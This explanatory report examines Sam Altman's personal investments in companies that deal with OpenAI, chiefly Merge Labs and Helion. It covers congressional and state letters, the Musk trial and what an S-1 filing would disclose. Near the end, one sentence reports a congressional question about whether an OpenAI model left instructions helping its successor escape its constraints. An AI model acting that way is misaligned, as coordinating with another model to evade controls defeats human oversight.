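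Stoke Space, a rocket maker in Washington state, is more like Merge. In summer 2025 Altman approached it about OpenAI acquiring the company or taking a controlling stake. The plan included data centres in space. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman explores multibillion-dollar space ventures in bid to rival Elon Musk* (2025) also described proposals for OpenAI to buy equity. Altman's family office, Hydrazine, had invested in Stoke, which the press reported only in April 2026. By then the talks were no longer active, and Altman had publicly called data centres in space "ridiculous".

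### Where Merge fits

Merge was the only company in the table below whose shares OpenAI bought. OpenAI turned down the chance to buy Helion shares and signed power agreements instead, and its reported connection with Oklo never went beyond a possible partnership. Some coverage of the Merge deal wrongly says that OpenAI had already invested in both companies, which makes Merge look like one more investment in a series.

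| Company | Altman's stake | His office | What OpenAI gave | Who proposed it | Reported recusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (power) | About a third; $1.7 billion at end of 2025 | Chairman until March 2026 | Agreements on buying future power | Altman, in late 2022 | From the decision and final terms | No power bought by May 2026 |
| Helion (shares) | As above | As above | Nothing; he proposed about $500 million | Altman | From the formal decision | OpenAI declined |
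| Oklo | Shareholder | Chairman until April 2025 | Nothing known | No known proposal | Left the board first | No known deal |
| Rain AI | Invested over $1 million | None known | Letter of intent for $51 million of chips | Not reported | Not reported | No known purchases |
| Retro Biosciences | $258 million | None known | Research help and a custom model | Retro | OpenAI says he was not directly involved | Results published in 2025 |
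| Reddit | Over $600 million in March 2024; since sold | Former director | Reported $200 million for content | Arose from mediation | Board approved terms; he helped negotiate | Signed May 2024 |
| Cerebras | $3.2 million | None known | $10 billion computing deal | Not reported | General statement only | Deal made |
| Stoke Space | Held through family office; size unknown | None known | Nothing | Altman | Not reported | Talks lapsed |
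| Merge Labs | None, according to his spokesman | Co-founder and director | Cash for shares, amount undisclosed; research help | Not disclosed | General statement only | Announced January 2026 |

OpenAI refused the proposed Helion investment, from which Altman had the most to gain, but went ahead with Merge, where he reportedly held no shares. The refusal counts in OpenAI's favour because it shows that people in the company can turn down a proposal their chief executive badly wants. However, it is only one refusal, and the known objections to Helion were about its unproven technology. Merge's technology is also unproven.

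Buying shares also exposes OpenAI to a different kind of loss, because Merge has the money now and may need many years to produce a device. Under its agreements with Helion and Rain, OpenAI could wait for a working product before spending anything, and Reddit's content already existed. OpenAI's investment in Merge is limited by the size of the entire round, which was $252 million, about half of what Altman wanted OpenAI to put into Helion.

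Altman gave up the chair at Oklo before any deal with OpenAI, and he left Helion's board when a large deal approached, saying he could not sensibly hold both positions. At Merge, he remained a director after OpenAI had become the largest investor and promised a research collaboration. One could defend the difference on the grounds that he has no shares or money in Merge and that its dealings with OpenAI are far smaller than a deal for 50 gigawatts of power. But the reason he gave for leaving Helion's board, that he held roles at both companies, also applies to Merge.

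OpenAI disclosed more about its October 2025 purchase of Software Applications, one of the nine companies on the trial list, than about its investment in Merge. In announcing the purchase, OpenAI acknowledged that a fund associated with Altman had held a passive investment in the company, named the two executives who had led the deal, neither of them Altman, and stated that independent board committees had reviewed and approved it. The Merge announcement, less than three months later, contained no equivalent statement.

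## What critics, courts and officials have said, and the replies

Much of the January 2026 coverage treated the Merge investment as an ordinary funding story. The news site TechCrunch made the sharpest objection, calling the deal circular because OpenAI's money raises Merge's value, and Merge's products, if they work, could bring users to OpenAI. Bowden also called it circular.

### Is the investment circular?

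Critics had often called OpenAI's deals "circular" before. In autumn 2025 the chip maker Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which committed to filling data centres with millions of Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025). In such a deal the seller finances its own customer, which can make its sales look stronger than if the customer had raised the money elsewhere. FlowingData (2025), summarizing a New York Times analysis, said financial analysts had welcomed OpenAI's creativity but the arrangements had also raised fears of a bubble.

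The Merge deal, on its known terms, works differently, because OpenAI's cash goes to Merge and there is no report of any of it coming back. That would change if Merge spent the money on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has not said whether Merge will pay for the research help OpenAI promised. Otherwise, OpenAI has invested in a company whose success would help its own business, as strategic investors normally do. A carmaker that funds a battery startup also raises the startup's value and hopes to benefit from its product later.

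The charge would be serious if the added value reached Altman, but his spokesman says he holds no Merge shares. OpenAI says it invested because brain-computer interfaces will let people interact with AI more naturally. That is a reason to back some company in the field, but it does not explain why OpenAI picked the one its chief executive had helped to start. OpenAI may have had good reasons. Merge hopes to avoid implanting electrodes in brain tissue, which would matter for a mass-market product, and the best-known alternative, Neuralink, belongs to Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI. But OpenAI has not said whether it considered any other company.

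### From one deal to a whole portfolio

Complaints about Altman's outside holdings predate Merge. In *California's Attorney General Must Investigate OpenAI's Non-Profit Status and Valuation* (2024), the advocacy group Public Citizen objected to OpenAI's partnerships with companies in which Altman had substantial shares. It raised the possibility of improper inurement, in which insiders profit from a charity's assets.

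A Wall Street Journal investigation in April 2026 drew much more attention to the subject. Its main example was the proposed Helion investment, and Merge was a small part of it. According to Business Today, the Journal also reported that Altman had pledged startup shares as collateral for a JPMorgan line of credit, which he used to make further investments. A higher valuation for the pledged shares may let him borrow more, so he can benefit from a gain without selling them. Business Today's summary does not specify which shares he pledged.

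Boards of public companies typically restrict their top executives' outside investments and pay them largely in company stock. OpenAI did neither with Altman, at least in the usual form. Some shareholders privately wondered whether he should lead the company through a share offering and suggested Taylor as a possible successor.

A second Journal report followed in June. According to 新智元, the newspaper identified more than 80 companies in Altman's portfolio, concentrated in computing, energy and biomedicine, and found that at least ten had reached or were negotiating deals with OpenAI. 新智元 presents this as proof that Altman uses OpenAI as a personal cash machine, but the count alone cannot prove that. OpenAI buys so much computing power and electricity that an investor with stakes in hundreds of startups would own part of some of its partners even if he never mentioned them at OpenAI. Helion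 and Stoke Space are stronger evidence, because Altman himself reportedly proposed those deals.

### Congress and the state attorneys general

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman about whether investments of nonprofit money were artificially inflating the valuations of startups. He asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer, its general counsel or another officer responsible for the audit committee. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about that committee and about OpenAI's past and present conflict of interest policies. The deadline was 22 May. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that Comer had demanded testimony from Altman, but the letter contains no such demand. The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI faced no legal penalty for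 missing the deadline.

Comer's letter discussed Helion but did not name Merge. Its factual claims about Altman come from press reports, mainly the Journal's April article, so it is not independent evidence that those reports are right. His concern about charitable donations is also a poor fit for OpenAI. Musk gave the organization $38 million in its early years, but most of the money it spends today comes from investors and customers. The request for documents is more useful than the theory behind it, because records of the audit committee's work would show whether it had reviewed the Merge investment.

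Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to Paul Atkins, who chairs the SEC. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists their states as Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, and Reuters names the same ten. The Decoder incorrectly counted six.

They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". The conflicts are easy to document. Self-dealing is harder to show, since the most striking example, the $500 million proposal for Helion, is one that OpenAI refused. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI's filings to disclose four things, according to Columbia Gorge News:

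1. All of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future.
2. Every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's participation for the benefit of a company in which he has a personal financial interest, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it.
3. The circumstances of his removal in 2023, including the board's findings about his candour and his failure to disclose outside investments, and what OpenAI has done since to fix the problem.
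4. The arrangements for managing and disclosing his conflicts after the offering.

Neither West Virginia's statement nor the press accounts of the letter mention Merge. Merge was therefore probably not a main subject of the letter, though the letter could mention it in passing. More importantly, the first two demands depend on Altman having a financial interest, so if he has none in Merge, OpenAI could meet both without disclosing anything about that deal.

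The attorneys general said the matter concerned them because state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's shares once index funds included the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). The direct risk from a deal like Merge is tiny. If OpenAI had paid for the whole $252 million round and lost everything, the loss would equal about 0.03% of its reported $850 billion valuation, or roughly $30,000 for a pension fund with $100 million in OpenAI shares. The argument is stronger as a concern about how the company makes decisions, because a board that cannot refuse its chief executive on small deals may also be unable to do so on large ones.

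Neither letter has produced a visible result. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to Comer, and his committee does not appear to have announced a next step by December 2026. OpenAI may well have replied privately, as companies often do. The SEC declined to comment to Reuters. It has announced no investigation, although 新智元 states that one is under way; the letter to the SEC only asked for scrutiny. SEC staff examine every company's S-1 before a share offering, so they could be questioning OpenAI on these points privately.

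Some pressure on the SEC comes from the other side of politics. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organizations, also asked the agency to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks. In a July commentary in Fortune (2026), the coalition complained that the SEC was proposing to require less disclosure from companies with higher valuations, and called on the agency to pause the offering or attach conditions to it.

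Several other official inquiries into OpenAI in 2026 concern different matters. In June, a group of states subpoenaed the company over possible harm to users, Fortune (2026) reported. In August, House Democrats sent it 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. In October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

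### What the Musk trial decided

Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his donations and had unjustly enriched themselves. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit and wanted both men removed and OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company reversed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

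Musk's lawyers used Altman's investments to suggest that he had profited from his position and to attack his credibility, though the investments were not the basis of Musk's claims. "The defendants absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman," Molo told the jury. Altman had described himself on the stand as "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that the documents and every other important witness supported him. She overstated her case, since Musk's lawyers had cited testimony from Murati and Toner against Altman's credibility. But she was right that the jury could decide whether Musk's donations came with conditions without judging Altman's general character.

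On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The limit was three years, and he had filed in 2024. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) noted. They also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

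The outcome of Musk's suit is therefore not evidence either way on whether Altman dealt improperly. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled the question, because the claims concerned OpenAI's change of structure rather than the fairness of its deals with Helion or Reddit. OpenAI invested in Merge after Musk sued.

The trial's lasting contribution was evidence, especially the list of Altman's holdings and his own account of what recusal meant. Musk had reasons to want that evidence to look bad. He launched a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023 and owns Neuralink, so Altman's removal would have weakened a competitor of xAI and perhaps also of Neuralink. Those interests are a good reason to distrust his lawyers' choice of examples and their harshest interpretations, but they do not change the value of Altman's shares or what Altman said under oath.

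### The case for Altman and the board

Taylor told the court that Altman had been "transparent" and had recused himself from the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder. As chair of OpenAI's board, Taylor is in a position to know what Altman discloses to it, unlike most of the critics. But he joined after the 2023 firing, so he did not see firsthand what Altman told the previous directors. In defending Altman, he is also defending his own board's supervision. That does not make his testimony wrong, and nobody has identified a holding that Altman hid from the current board.

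A Helion spokesperson also supported Altman's account, telling GeekWire that he had recused himself from a potential agreement with OpenAI, though Helion has an obvious interest in staying on good terms with him. OpenAI's refusal to invest is more persuasive evidence, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Altman can direct the company's money wherever he likes. The Journal investigation that his critics rely on also reported that refusal.

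There is also a reasonable defence of the portfolio itself. Altman was a professional startup investor before he ran OpenAI, and he first backed Helion around the time OpenAI was founded, when nobody could have expected OpenAI to need gigawatts of electricity. He could not easily have sold such shares later, and because he took no direct equity in OpenAI, it is unsurprising that most of his wealth is elsewhere. Directors who want a chief executive with his connections have to accept some conflicts and manage them.

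This defence does not work for Merge, because Altman helped to found it while he was already running OpenAI, in a field where OpenAI had a foreseeable interest. The defence for Merge is that he has no shares in it, which does not apply to Helion. Each deal has a respectable justification, but because the justifications differ, a board that relied on the same general assurance for both would be missing something.

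### The share offering and what it would reveal

OpenAI submitted its S-1 confidentially in June 2026, and within weeks the news site The Information published details from it. 新智元, relaying that leak, reports that 45% of OpenAI's first-quarter spending went to related parties. Revenue from related parties was $758 million, twelve times the figure a year earlier, and OpenAI paid for some of its computing with $488 million of its own shares. It had also committed to buying $665 billion of chips, energy and data-centre capacity.

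These numbers mostly do not bear on the questions about Altman. Accounting rules count large shareholders as related parties, and Microsoft is both OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power and one of its largest investors. OpenAI had already warned prospective investors that Microsoft provides "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*. That dependence is a business risk, but it does not involve an OpenAI executive with a personal stake in the supplier, and both companies have reason to bargain hard. The leaked totals, as 新智元 relays them, do not separate out companies linked to Altman. One of them, Cerebras, has a $10 billion contract, which would be about 1.5% of the $665 billion if all of it counts towards that sum.

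The public will have to wait for a fuller account, because in September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), a company must publish its S-1 at least 15 days before it starts the "road show" at which it presents its shares to investors, and the offering usually follows a week or two later. OpenAI could therefore keep the document private until about three or four weeks before the sale.

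A public S-1 would have to disclose Altman's pay, his holdings in OpenAI, and deals from the past three financial years in which he has a material interest. If OpenAI files publicly in 2027 and uses calendar financial years, that period will include 2024, when it signed its agreements with Reddit and Helion. If it waits until 2028, the filing could omit deals from 2024 that are already complete.

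The disclosure rule is also narrower than what the attorneys general requested. It covers transactions that a company has made or is proposing, so OpenAI would not ordinarily have to describe the Helion investment it turned down. The rule may not cover the Merge investment either. That investment might still appear in the notes to OpenAI's accounts if OpenAI bought enough of Merge to have significant influence over it, which accountants usually presume at 20% of the voting shares. Even then, OpenAI could decide that a stake costing at most $252 million was too small to mention beside commitments of $665 billion.
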